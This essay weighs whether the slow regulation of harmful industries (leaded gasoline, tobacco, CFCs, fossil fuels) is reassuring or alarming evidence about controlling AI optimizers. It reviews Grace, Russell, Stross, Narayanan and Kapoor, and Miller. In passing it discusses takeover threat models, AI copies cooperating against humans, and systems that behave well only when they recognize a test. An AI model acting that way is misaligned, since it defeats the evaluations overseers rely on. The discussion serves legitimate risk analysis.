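# What the late correction of corporate harms shows about controlling optimizers

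## How corporate history came to be used as evidence about AI

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI systems to companies. They reason that a company chooses its actions by how well they serve profit, which is not the same as the public good, and that a large company can do things no single person can. If a future AI system fits that description too, societies already have some experience with such systems. Five cases come up repeatedly: lead compounds in gasoline; tobacco; asbestos, a fibrous mineral that builders used for insulation and that causes cancer; chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that thin the ozone layer; and fossil fuels, whose emissions warm the climate. In each case, an industry kept selling a product long after somebody had good reason to think it did serious harm.

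Writers draw different lessons from these cases. Katja Grace has argued that they show society can control powerful systems with harmful goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the novelist Charles Stross, who calls companies "slow AI", have made versions of a more alarming argument, that society barely controls even slow systems staffed by human beings. A third, sceptical reading is that the record supports very little about AI in either direction.

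### Four terms

An *optimizer* is a system that selects actions by how well they serve a goal. It can be a program, an animal or an organization. A phone's route planner, for example, compares routes and picks the fastest.

A system is *misaligned* when it pursues a goal that differs from what the people affected want. A taxi driver whose pay rises with the meter has a reason to take a longer route, and if he takes it he is misaligned with his passenger, even if he drives well. The mismatch can stay hidden for a long time. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which from its performance until it is put in a maze with blue doors.

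A *superintelligence* is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, includes creativity and social intuition among these tasks, as well as book learning. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, calls companies superintelligent only in a limited sense: a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have come up with general relativity.

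An *externality* is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Helbling's *Externalities*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of a home owner who lives near a smokestack. The home owner breathes the smoke but has no say in the price that the factory and its customers agree on.

### How far a company is an optimizer for profit

The standard statement of the profit goal comes from the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, describes the executive as an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. This is a claim about what executives owe to owners, not what they do, and Friedman qualifies it. Some corporations exist to run a hospital or a school. The executive is "also a person in his own right", with duties to his conscience and country,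 and may refuse to work for particular firms. Friedman objects only to executives who spend the owners' money on their own causes. He adds that they may not get away with it for long, because the owners can dismiss them and the customers can go elsewhere. These pressures seem a better reason to expect profit-seeking than assuming that businessmen are greedy.

Hubinger and his co-authors set a stricter test for the word "optimizer". A system passes only if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs and scores them against an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it fails the test because its designer did the searching. A company passes in part. When a finance department ranks three factory sites by projected return, it is searching against an explicit objective. But much of what companies do is routine, and some profitable routines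 may survive only because rivals with costlier ones went bankrupt. In that case the selection happened in the market, and the company is closer to the bottle cap. Managers also lack the time and information to find the best option, so they often stop at one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The distinction matters when a new rule is introduced, because staff who search for the most profitable plan may well find a way round it, while staff who merely follow a routine will not look for one.

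The description is also loose because the people inside a company want things besides its profit. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two gaps in AI systems: one between what designers intend and the objective they specify, and another between that objective and the one the finished system pursues. In a company, the first gap is between the public good and profit, and the second is between profit and what managers and staff want, such as salary, promotion, a quiet life or pride in the work. The second gap can help or harm the public. An engineer who reports a hazard against orders may cost the company money, but so may a manager who conceals the hazard to protect this year's bonus, leaving his successor to deal with the lawsuits.

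In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales model how owners with scruples can end up holding a company that is run as if they had none. In their model, a company can choose a clean or a dirty action. Suppose a factory earns $100 million with the dirty method and $90 million with the clean one, and the dirty method does $30 million of damage to people who own no shares. The dirty method earns $10 million more profit but leaves society as a whole $20 million worse off, because its profit minus the damage is only $70 million.

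Now let each shareholder put a weight λ on the damage, from 0 for complete indifference to 1 for treating it as fully as important as profit. A shareholder with a vote will choose clean if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage.

With these figures the condition is 90 > 100 − 30λ, so anyone whose λ exceeds one third votes for the clean factory. That does not require exceptional altruism. But Hart and Zingales also assume that people feel responsible only for decisions they take part in. If nobody asks the same shareholder to vote, he will willingly hold shares in the dirty factory and pay full price for them. The company's market value is then higher under the dirty method, so a board that maximizes market value will choose it. It is uncertain how well the assumption about responsibility fits real investors, but the model shows that one cannot infer a company's conduct from the character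 of its owners.

### From a comparison to a body of evidence

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point about employees. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he classes both companies and future superintelligences as "non-human optimizers". He observes that Facebook's employees all know that users enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

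Alexander was replying to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued in a BuzzFeed essay that technology billionaires imagine a ruthless AI because they are ruthless in business themselves. Alexander took this as an attempt to dismiss the risk by pointing to a resemblance. He found that very odd, since stars resemble fusion power plants and nobody infers that fusion plants can never exist. Some of his readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had offered no argument against AI risk. Whoever was right about Chiang, people who accept that companies and AI systems are alike in some respect still need to know how companies have behaved and what it took to stop them before they can judge whether to worry more or less about AI.

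Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, says that people who accept the comparison draw different conclusions from it, mostly along political lines. Some conclude that companies threaten human values just as a misaligned superintelligence would, and that society should control companies far more tightly or get rid of them. Others point to the enormous growth of wealth over the last two centuries, regard the side effects as fairly minor, and see no reason to fear AI if this is what misaligned superintelligence looks like. A third group admits the problems but thinks society controls companies well enough to get the benefits, and hopes to learn from this how to control AI. Miles addresses his reply to this third group.

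Each of these positions depends on history more than its holders tend to acknowledge. Calling the side effects "minor" is a claim about the size of the harm, and "well enough" is a claim about how fast and how completely society corrected it. Critics of companies also cite cases. O'Reilly's *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* cites fossil-fuel companies that deny climate change, drug companies that peddle opioids and food companies that encourage obesity, all nominally controlled by human executives and boards.

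Some recent writers instead use this history as evidence about the firms that build AI. The *Financial Times*, in *AI companies are just companies*, predicts that when profit conflicts with such a firm's stated principles, profit will win every time. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, describes how American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks the large AI firms have taken a radically different course by flooding public debate with talk of future risks. Reasoning from tobacco companies to AI companies compares one group of companies with another. Conclusions about AI systems themselves also require the much larger assumption that companies and programs are alike in the ways that make control easy or hard.

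On the corporate side, the five histories can at least show how long *correction* took once an industry was doing serious harm and people had good reason to know it, how complete the correction was, and what made it faster or slower. Correction here means a change, imposed on an industry or accepted by it, that reduces a harm the industry causes.

### Four dates and the lags between them

The time taken to correct a harm depends on which events mark the start and finish, and four dates are useful for this. The *warning date* is when a qualified person first stated the harm publicly and gave reasons. The *evidence date* is when published evidence became strong enough that most independent experts accepted the harm. The *rule date* is when the first binding rule that materially cut the harm took effect. The *end date* is when the harmful use had almost stopped in the place under discussion.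 A *lag* is the time between two of these dates, and a figure for it is meaningful only if both dates are named.

Take an invented wood varnish. In 1920 a factory doctor publishes a report that its vapour damages the kidneys of the men who apply it, and explains how. In 1955 large studies of workers appear and most independent experts accept the harm. A government ban on indoor use takes effect in 1965 and removes most of the exposure. By 1980 hardly anyone in the country uses the varnish at all. One history yields four lags:

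| Clock starts at | Years to the rule date (1965) | Years to the end date (1980) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date (1920) | 45 | 60 |
| Evidence date (1955) | 10 | 25 |

A writer can truthfully report a lag of ten years to praise the regulators or sixty to condemn them. The often-quoted figure of 17 years for a medical finding to reach patients has a related weakness, because the studies behind it used different start and end points.

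Neither starting date is neutral. Somebody has probably warned against most products, including many that turned out to be harmless, so counting from the warning date credits the doctor of 1920 with knowledge that nobody could confirm until later. Counting from the evidence date favours the industry, because a company that funds most of the research on its own product, or withholds awkward findings, can delay that date by years, which the count then leaves out. Deciding when "most independent experts" were convinced also takes some judgement. Even a carefully dated lag doesn't measure damage, since sixty years of a varnish that a few hundred craftsmen use may hurt fewer people than ten years of a fuel that every driver burns.

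### What counts as control

The word "control" is ambiguous, which causes as much trouble as the dates do. It can mean that the harm stops, as it nearly does with the varnish by 1980; that the harm continues within limits set by society, as it does after the 1965 ban; or that the company's aims change, so that the people who run it no longer choose the harmful course even when it is profitable.

A harm can quite easily be stopped or limited without changing the aim that caused it. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters by the cost of the harm they do to others, as Helbling recounts. Apply a $30 million tax to the dirty factory described above and its profit falls from $100 million to $70 million, against $90 million for the clean one. A board that cares only about profit will now clean up. The harm stops but the aim is unchanged, so if a later government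 repeals the tax, the dirty method becomes the more profitable one again. A factory that could vary its output by degrees would cut its pollution only until a further cut cost more than the tax it saved, which would limit the harm and also leave the aim unchanged. If instead the shareholders vote, and most of them have a λ above one third, then the aim itself changes, unlike under the tax, and the factory goes clean without any tax and stays clean after a repeal.

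Hart and Zingales favour such votes partly because they doubt that governments can write every rule needed. A regulation requiring companies to treat workers with dignity, for instance, would be very hard to draft. They also concede that managers allowed to pursue ethical ends may use that permission as cover for pursuing their own.

When Miles's hopeful camp calls companies well controlled, it means that the harm they do is bounded. Alignment research of the kind that Hubinger and his co-authors describe tries to change a system's aims, closing the gap between its objective and what its designers intended. An industry that gave up its product under a ban and spent the next decade lobbying against other bans would meet the first standard of control but fail the second, because its aims would not have changed.

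## The case that the record is reassuring

Companies have pursued profit on a large scale for generations, and some have done great damage along the way, yet the world is still here and far richer than it was. People who take comfort from this rarely set the argument out in full. In steps, it runs:

1. Companies are powerful optimizers, and their goals match the public good only in part.
2. Some of them did serious harm in pursuit of those goals.
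3. Courts, regulators, scientists, journalists and competitors reduced the harm.
4. Civilization survived and grew richer.
5. Therefore a society can live with powerful misaligned optimizers.

Hardly anyone, including alarmed writers, disputes that companies are powerful or that some did harm. Writers disagree about how much comfort to take from what happened next. "Reduced" is a weak standard, which the invented varnish meets even though the ban came 45 years after the doctor's warning. Survival is a weaker standard still, since an industry can shorten millions of lives without endangering civilization. The five steps imply that societies can survive optimizers of this kind, but not that societies control them well.

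Some of the best evidence that regulators reduce harm comes from outside the five famous cases, in aviation. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) cites a 95% fall in deaths in American commercial aviation over twenty years and credits the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new aircraft before it enters service. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) covers a longer period and says safety rules and international protocols "contributed to" a more than thousandfold improvement. "Contributed" seems the right word, because better engines and navigation presumably account for much of the improvement too. Aviation is also an easy case, because a crash is public and immediate, and it kills the airline's own customers, which gives the airline a commercial reason to prevent the next one. Drivers who burned leaded gasoline slowly poisoned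 strangers and had no commercial reason to stop. The 2023 paper concedes that aviation rules are "written in blood", meaning that regulators learned from accidents, and argues for that reason that AI rules should come before the accidents.

### Grace's argument from companies

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, puts corporate history to a different use. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future.) She first sets out the usual case for expecting a catastrophe from AI, then rewrites it with companies in the place of AI systems. Condensed, the two versions look like this:

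| The case about AI | The same case about companies |
|---|---|
| A superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, because goal-directed systems are economically valuable. | A company will probably be goal-directed, for the same reason. |
| Its goals will probably be disastrous for humans, because nobody knows how to specify human goals, and disastrous goals can be useful for a time. | A company's goals will probably be disastrous, for the same reasons. |
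| A set of such systems could take control of the future, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power. | A set of ill-motivated companies could take control in either way. |

The substitution isn't perfect. One reason to expect goal-directed AI is that machine learning may produce it by accident, and nobody makes companies by machine learning. Grace grants that a couple of pieces don't carry over but doesn't think the argument depends on them. Other parts fit companies very closely. The AI version already uses "maximize company revenue" as an example of a goal that is useful at first and ruinous later.

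If the reasoning were sound, people should expect companies to destroy the world or take it over. Grace observes that the argument identifies real problems with companies, but that people do not generally consider them existential threats. So the argument "proves too much", and something in it must be false or missing.

This is a much more modest use of history than the five-step argument. It requires only that companies will not end civilization, not that regulators were quick or even competent, so a fifty-year delay over leaded gasoline does not weaken it. The conclusion is modest too, because showing that an argument is bad does not show that its conclusion is false. Grace ends her essay by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

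The appeal to what people generally believe need not persuade anyone who already regards companies as a threat on that scale, as some of the people Robert Miles describes do. They can accept the corporate version of the argument and deny that it proves too much. The original argument is also about what will happen eventually, and companies have existed for only a limited time. Most people will still side with Grace, but history supports their judgement about companies without quite proving it.

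She comes closest to the reassuring reading when she describes the world in which her objection holds, which looks much like the present one. Large systems pursue goals that differ from human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are glad the systems exist. The systems seek power and cause problems, which human beings keep under control "for some definition of 'under control'". With that qualifier, control here need only mean that the harm stays short of catastrophe. Tobacco was under control in that sense throughout the twentieth century, while it killed millions of smokers.

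Other parts of the essay suggest why such systems might stay within bounds. Grace notes that even very bad people seldom do anything too objectionable, because it is not in their interests. She imagines superintelligent systems that work to increase Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. People buy huge amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing all the humans never looks like the best way to sell more. A pollution tax similarly gives a firm a reason to cut its smoke, though a weaker one if the firm can evade the tax. Grace adds that incentives probably keep a narrower range of goals safe as the system becomes more capable.

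### What keeps companies from being deadly

Grace expects critics to answer that companies are made of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, or that companies are not smart enough or not coherent enough to destroy the world. She replies that any of these may be true, but then anyone making the argument about AI must name the feature that makes it apply to AI and not to companies. This seems fair, and whoever names the feature must also show that AI systems will differ from companies in that respect.

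The most direct reply to this case is that companies have no clear route to becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity. Any one company employs a small fraction of the world's people. Its employees only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. On this view, AI systems face no comparable limit, and developers will keep making them more capable because people want things that current systems cannot provide. Rivalry adds to this demand. If one political party uses an AI system to place its election advertisements, the other needs a better system just to have the same chance of winning as before.

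The repaired argument starts from the prediction that developers will keep going until their systems could overpower everyone, rather than from systems somewhat more capable than a human being. Companies don't fit that description, so the argument no longer implies the same conclusion about them. The repair works logically, but the argument now depends on a forecast about technology that corporate history can neither confirm nor refute.

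A defender of Grace can still object that the power needed for a takeover will rise. A modern soldier is far more lethal than one with a sword and shield, but no single soldier can seize a country, because other people have modern weapons too and a coup needs accomplices who trust each other. With experience, societies may likewise learn to control AI systems, and may use some systems to restrain others. Whether this helps depends mainly on whether progress leaves enough time to learn and whether AI systems would cooperate against humans, which might be easier for copies of one program than for soldiers.

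Another reply accepts the comparison with human organizations but holds that governments are a better choice than companies, because the worst risks should come from the most powerful organizations. Governments built nuclear arsenals and several times apparently came close to using them. Some seized enormous power over their own people and brought disaster on them. This record is not wholly bleak, since no government has ruled everybody or lasted indefinitely. But companies may have stayed within bounds partly because governments were powerful enough to constrain them. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear arsenal, for example. It is not obvious what would constrain a superintelligence in the same way.

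Judge Glock, director of research at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, finds the history of the same weapons reassuring. In *Tech Panic, Then and Now* (2025), an AdamSmithWorks podcast interview, he calls them the one clear case of an invention that could end civilization. The great powers once had some 40,000 warheads pointed at each other. That number has since fallen by about 90%, and nobody has used the weapons on a mass scale. He thinks this should make people more optimistic about AI, which seems to him more manageable than the bomb.

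The fall in warheads is evidence that governments can reduce a danger they created. The absence of a nuclear war is much weaker evidence. If the chance of one had been 1% in every year from 1945 to 2025, the chance of getting through all eighty years without one would still have been about 45% (0.99^80). The absence of a nuclear war therefore doesn't show that the risk was much lower than 1% a year. Corporate harms are better evidence in this respect, because there are many of them and each leaves a record of how people responded.

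### Reasoning from the history of regulation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on that wider record in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) summarizes their historical claim about safety, which is that technologies normally go through early chaos before regulations catch up and impose order. His examples are American meatpacking and coal mining.

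Neither industry fits the claim well. The economic historian Price Fishback found that no single explanation fits early American safety regulation in every industry. In manufacturing, states with larger average establishments adopted safety rules earlier. In coal mining, however, large employers worked to narrow the rules and weaken their enforcement, and they pressed for regulations that officials would enforce more against workers than against managers. *Working at the Speed of Profit* (Smith, 2024) reports that regulators have largely left alone the speed of meatpacking lines, which causes frequent and often disabling injuries. Workers have complained about it for over a century. The federal government sets the maximum speed without considering its effect on workers, and it has authorized faster lines at the industry's urging. Regulations may therefore catch up with one of an industry's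 harms, such as unsafe meat, without catching up with others, such as injuries to the workers who cut it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when somebody deploys a system, not when a laboratory develops it. A long chain of events connects development to deployment, which gives companies, institutions and governments many chances to shape the outcome. Their argument relies more on these chances than on the goodwill of industry. They think control without alignment is possible and not even particularly hard. Bans and pollution taxes control companies in this way.

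Thompson had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, using the history of computer security to show the sort of intervention they have in mind. The early internet let malicious programs spread from machine to machine and do billions of dollars of damage. Defenders responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and repairing faulty software faster, rather than by restricting access to computers. The American government did limit the export of encryption software, but courts and later administrations rolled the limits back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

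They admit that the transition hurt. For a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also admit that the United States is poor at the ordinary policymaking their approach relies on. But the culprits in this history were mostly outside attackers, and the firms that sold the software had at least some interest in stopping them. The history is therefore good evidence that a society can adapt to a new danger, but weaker evidence about an industry that earns its money from the harmful product itself and will pay to keep selling it.

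Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance has limits. They warn in their guide that powerful technologies have effects nobody predicts, and they make no forecast for the period after the advanced but not superintelligent AI they describe. The legal review site Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan rates society's preparation for catastrophic risks as on track, with work to do, but he also tells his audience to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". That warning makes it odd to cite him as evidence that companies have been successfully controlled, since he seems to find AI reassuring partly because he thinks companies are the bigger worry.

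Critics dispute the inference from past technologies to AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI will continue the pattern of earlier inventions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will make obsolete any list of things AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that the main limits on AI lie outside the system, so a better design cannot remove them. This disagreement resembles the one over Grace's incentives. Laws, owners and institutions restrained companies whose abilities stayed roughly the same, and the two sides disagree about whether such outside limits would hold for a system whose abilities grew quickly.

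Glock is more specific about when regulation works. He thinks some past scares were justified, especially those over leaded gasoline and CFCs, but not the fear that television was ruining America. His first test is whether a technology imposes an externality. Drivers did not pay for the lead that other people breathed, and lawsuits could not have made them pay, because when everyone loses a couple of IQ points nobody can say who should sue whom. His second test is whether the government can give a clear order, such as "Do not put lead in gasoline". American regulators' demand of television was roughly "Do not be a vast wasteland", and Glock says its vagueness led to favouritism and worse programmes.

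Both tests seem sensible. They make the good outcomes look less like luck, but they also limit how far those outcomes generalize. Glock does not see many externalities in ordinary AI use. He does not dismiss the possibility that AI could turn on its makers, but he says nobody knows what would prevent it, so he thinks calls for a pause are absurd. A worried reader could accept each of these steps and conclude the opposite, because if society controlled lead and CFCs only when there was a single chemical to ban, those successes offer little comfort about a danger nobody knows how to prevent. Glock himself cites the standard investment fund warning that past returns do not guarantee future results.

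## The case that the record is alarming

Banning leaded gasoline or CFCs needed only a short, clear order, and the firms that made them were ordinary companies with offices that an inspector could visit. Alarmed writers find this the worrying part. If a society struggled for decades with problems as manageable as these, it should expect to do worse against something quicker and cleverer. Their argument moves from an easier case to a harder one:

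1. Companies are fairly easy to correct. They act slowly, they depend on human staff, the law applies to them, and they are no smarter than their critics.
2. Correcting them still took decades in the best-known cases, and sometimes failed.
3. An AI system that was faster and more capable than a company would be harder to correct.
4. So society would probably correct such a system too late, or not at all.

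The histories support the second premise, but the argument depends more on the third. That premise would be hard to deny if AI systems differed from companies only in speed and ability, because institutions that fail at an easier task will fail at a harder one of the same kind. But other things also affect how hard a harm is to correct. Lead poisoning and lung cancer developed slowly, which gave officials time to act but also hid the harm from them, so a faster harm may be easier to notice. A program also lacks some of a company's defences, since it employs no voters and engineers can run the same copy a thousand times to see what it does. However, the firm that owns the program employs voters and lawyers, and a capable program might behave well only when it recognizes a test. The third premise is plausible, but it depends on speed and ability outweighing all the other differences.

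### Machines with human parts

In an interview with John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, which the NZ Herald also carried, Russell suggested thinking of the fossil-fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximizing its profit, and said "it has won". He described it as "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine". He considers it more or less superintelligent, and thinks this is how it outwitted everyone else.

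Russell objects mainly to the fixed objective. The World Socialist Movement's summary of his BBC lectures, *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, reports that he thinks it silly to blame companies for acting as profit-maximizing algorithms, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". He wants AI designers to build systems that check with people from time to time whether they are doing the right thing. The interview likens this to a carbon tax. The comparison seems loose, because a tax leaves a company's aim unchanged and Russell wants systems with a different aim. He also blames governments. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that letting private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" is a total dereliction of duty.

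Calling the oil industry "superintelligent" conflicts with the easier-to-harder argument. If the industry won because it was smarter than everyone else, it was never an easy case, and the argument's first premise is false. Russell can still argue by analogy that people have already lost to one system with a fixed objective and may lose to another, but nobody can consistently make both arguments. The easier-to-harder argument needs a more modest explanation of the industry's success, namely that it had more money than its critics and a more direct interest in the outcome.

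Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, raises a similar difficulty about human staff in his 2023 essay. He grants that executives and directors generally try to restrain their companies, but thinks they often fail because the company pays them in stock options, which gives them "the same reward function as the machine" they govern. He cites Purdue Pharma, which persuaded regulators to limit the warnings planned for doctors who prescribed its opioid OxyContin, and marketed the drug as non-addictive. Purdue was eventually punished, but by then it had done most of the damage. If O'Reilly is right about pay, human staff make companies only a little easier to correct, so the lack of human staff would make an AI system only a little harder to correct.

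O'Reilly extends his criticism of companies to AI because he expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the companies that build and own them, unless those objectives change first. He also thinks regulators must adapt as fast as circumstances change, and cites their slow response to mortgage-backed derivatives before the 2009 financial crisis as a warning. He therefore criticizes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for proposing to regulate only future, more powerful systems. O'Reilly would start immediately, with a public register of powerful models and compulsory audits.

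### Why the usual checks might fail

Stross explains in more detail why regulation fails. He gave his talk in December 2017 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Leipzig, and published the text as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their arrival to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let people register a company for a fee. A company may make cars or beer, but it must also bring in revenue, or it will fail or a bigger company will take it over. It usually earns revenue by selling its product, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that money comes in regardless, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams.

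Regulators are supposed to prevent this, and Stross describes two ways they fail. One is capture. The people who understand an industry well enough to regulate it mostly come from that industry, and they may go on serving it. The other is delay. He says the European Union's rule requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that track them, would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it appeared in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track people. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that it went through five years of change in every calendar year. Stross concludes that the rule came nearly a century late by that measure (15 to 18 years at that rate make 75 to 90). Drivers' livelihoods depended on whether Uber was a taxi service, and he complains that it had operated for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled that it was.

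He moves from companies to AI in half a sentence, saying that the existing checks don't work very well against companies that resort to bribery and are "even worse against true AIs", which evolve too fast for the law. He offers no separate argument for this, although his conclusion depends on it. His worry is about tools such as the systems that choose what Facebook shows its users, not superintelligence, and he dismisses the idea that self-improving AI is coming as close to a religion. He gives regulation some credit for safer cars and for the bans on CFCs and leaded gasoline. But he concludes that dangerous new technologies are arriving just as the ways of regulating companies have proved inadequate, and admits that he has no answer.

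Stross traces much of the web's harm to the decision, around 1995, to fund it with advertising. In a friendly commentary on his talk, Boing Boing replies that if readers had paid a small sum for each page instead, the same companies would have pursued those payments just as ruthlessly. If so, correcting one harmful practice gives only temporary relief, because a company with the same goal will look for another.

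The economist James D. Miller has collected much more evidence of this kind. His essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) lists thirteen ways in which a superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with historical or biological cases, from the conquest of Mexico to cuckoos. Miller says he wrote it with extensive help from AI. He cites climate change and leaded gasoline as externalities, and argues that the developers of a superintelligence would likewise gain from their haste while everyone else shared the risk.

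His cases about speed bear more directly on the third premise. On August 1, 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital caused a flood of irrational trades. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes while its engineers tried to work out what to switch off. Miller says this invalidates the assumption that human supervisors can reliably intervene in automated processes. A single incident can't prove that much, but it does involve a fast machine, unlike the lead and tobacco cases. He also describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and ran the engine cleanly only during them. This suggests that stricter tests may not help if the system can recognize them.

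Miller, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all conclude that AI is dangerous. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt to its development. A review in *India's World* reports that they use leaded gasoline as an example of societies pressing on despite a known risk. None of these writers set out to count the risks that societies handled well, so their examples show that such failures happen but not how often.

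### Writers who conclude that companies are the danger

Ted Chiang accepts much of the same description of companies but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that picks strawberries and ends up covering the whole earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says such a machine would lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea, and that companies lack it too. Their leaders presumably have insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He finds it ironic that people propose to make AI friendly when society has "failed to teach corporations a sense of ethics".

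That failure could be a reason to expect the same failure with AI, but Chiang doesn't treat it as one. He writes that the fears are probably genuine but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Some of Scott Alexander's readers said that Chiang had made no claim against AI risk, but that sentence is evidence that he did. Chiang is concerned instead about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he wants companies to reconsider how they practise capitalism, not abandon it. The ruthlessness of technology billionaires might explain why Musk worries, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander also traces the idea of AI risk to Yudkowsky and to Bostrom, an Oxford professor, rather than to billionaires.

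An essay on the progressive news site Common Dreams goes further than Chiang. It says the futurists are right to voice their concerns, but describes the corporation as already devouring humanity and the earth in just the way they fear. It proposes that governments charter only companies that commit to social and environmental results as well as financial ones. This would change companies' aims, whereas most regulation only limits what they do.

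Singling out companies in this way requires some comparison with the alternatives. One commenter on Alexander's post objected that every economic system produces perverse incentives, and that systems that rely more on state force probably do worse. The history of ignored dangers gives this objection some support. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on risks that people minimized, "from leaded petrol to Chornobyl", and the Soviet state owned and ran the Chornobyl power station.

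The two conclusions call for different remedies, though they overlap. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) quotes Chiang's later remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". It treats sharing AI's energy costs fairly as a problem of incentives, and the tendency of AI models to answer confidently without evidence as a problem of technology. But it adds that developers choose to train models to please their users, and that choice is presumably related to profit.

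### An illustration of lag against growth

Invented numbers can illustrate why speed matters. Suppose a harmful company's influence doubles every 10 years, and 50 years pass between the warning date and the rule date. Its influence doubles five times and grows 32-fold. Now suppose an AI system's influence doubles every 4 months, and the lag is only 2 years. Its influence doubles six times and grows 64-fold. The AI system's influence grows twice as much as the company's before the rule date, even though society responds 25 times as fast.

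In general, influence that doubles every T years grows during a lag of L years by a factor of 2^(L/T). If the yearly harm is proportional to influence, the harm done during the whole lag is

T × (2^(L/T) − 1) / ln 2,

where one unit is a year of harm at the starting level and ln 2 is about 0.69.

| Doubling time | Lag (warning date to rule date) | Growth during the lag | Harm during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
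| 10 years | 50 years | 32-fold | 447 |
| 4 months | 2 years | 64-fold | 30 |
| 4 months | 20 months | 32-fold | 15 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 8-fold | 3 |

The last column is less alarming than the one before it. Starting from the same level, the slow company does about fifteen times as much harm before the rule arrives as the AI system does in its two years, because it has much longer to do it. The illustration therefore shows that a fast optimizer may be far more powerful when society responds, which matters if power helps it resist, but not that it does more damage before then.

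The illustration assumes that growth stays steady until the rule date. Steady growth can't last long at the faster rate. Doubling every 4 months for five years would multiply influence 32,768 times, and the system would presumably run short of customers or electricity first. The figures also treat influence as a single quantity, but a program that doubles its score on a test has not necessarily doubled its power over anyone.

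The comparison fails if institutions speed up enough. Growth during the lag depends only on how many doubling times fit into it, and a doubling time of 4 months is thirty times shorter than one of 10 years. To hold the AI system to the company's 32-fold growth, society would have to respond thirty times as fast, in 20 months. Some institutions have sped up that much. In May 2010, automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge and partly recover within minutes. Within weeks, regulators approved automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares. Few rules can take effect automatically, however, and legislatures and courts will probably go on taking years as long as people have to argue a case before them.

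### What customers wanted, and what came late

One could object that the oil industry didn't outwit anybody, since people bought gasoline to get to work and coal to keep warm. Russell's "it has won" might then mean only that the industry sold people what they wanted.

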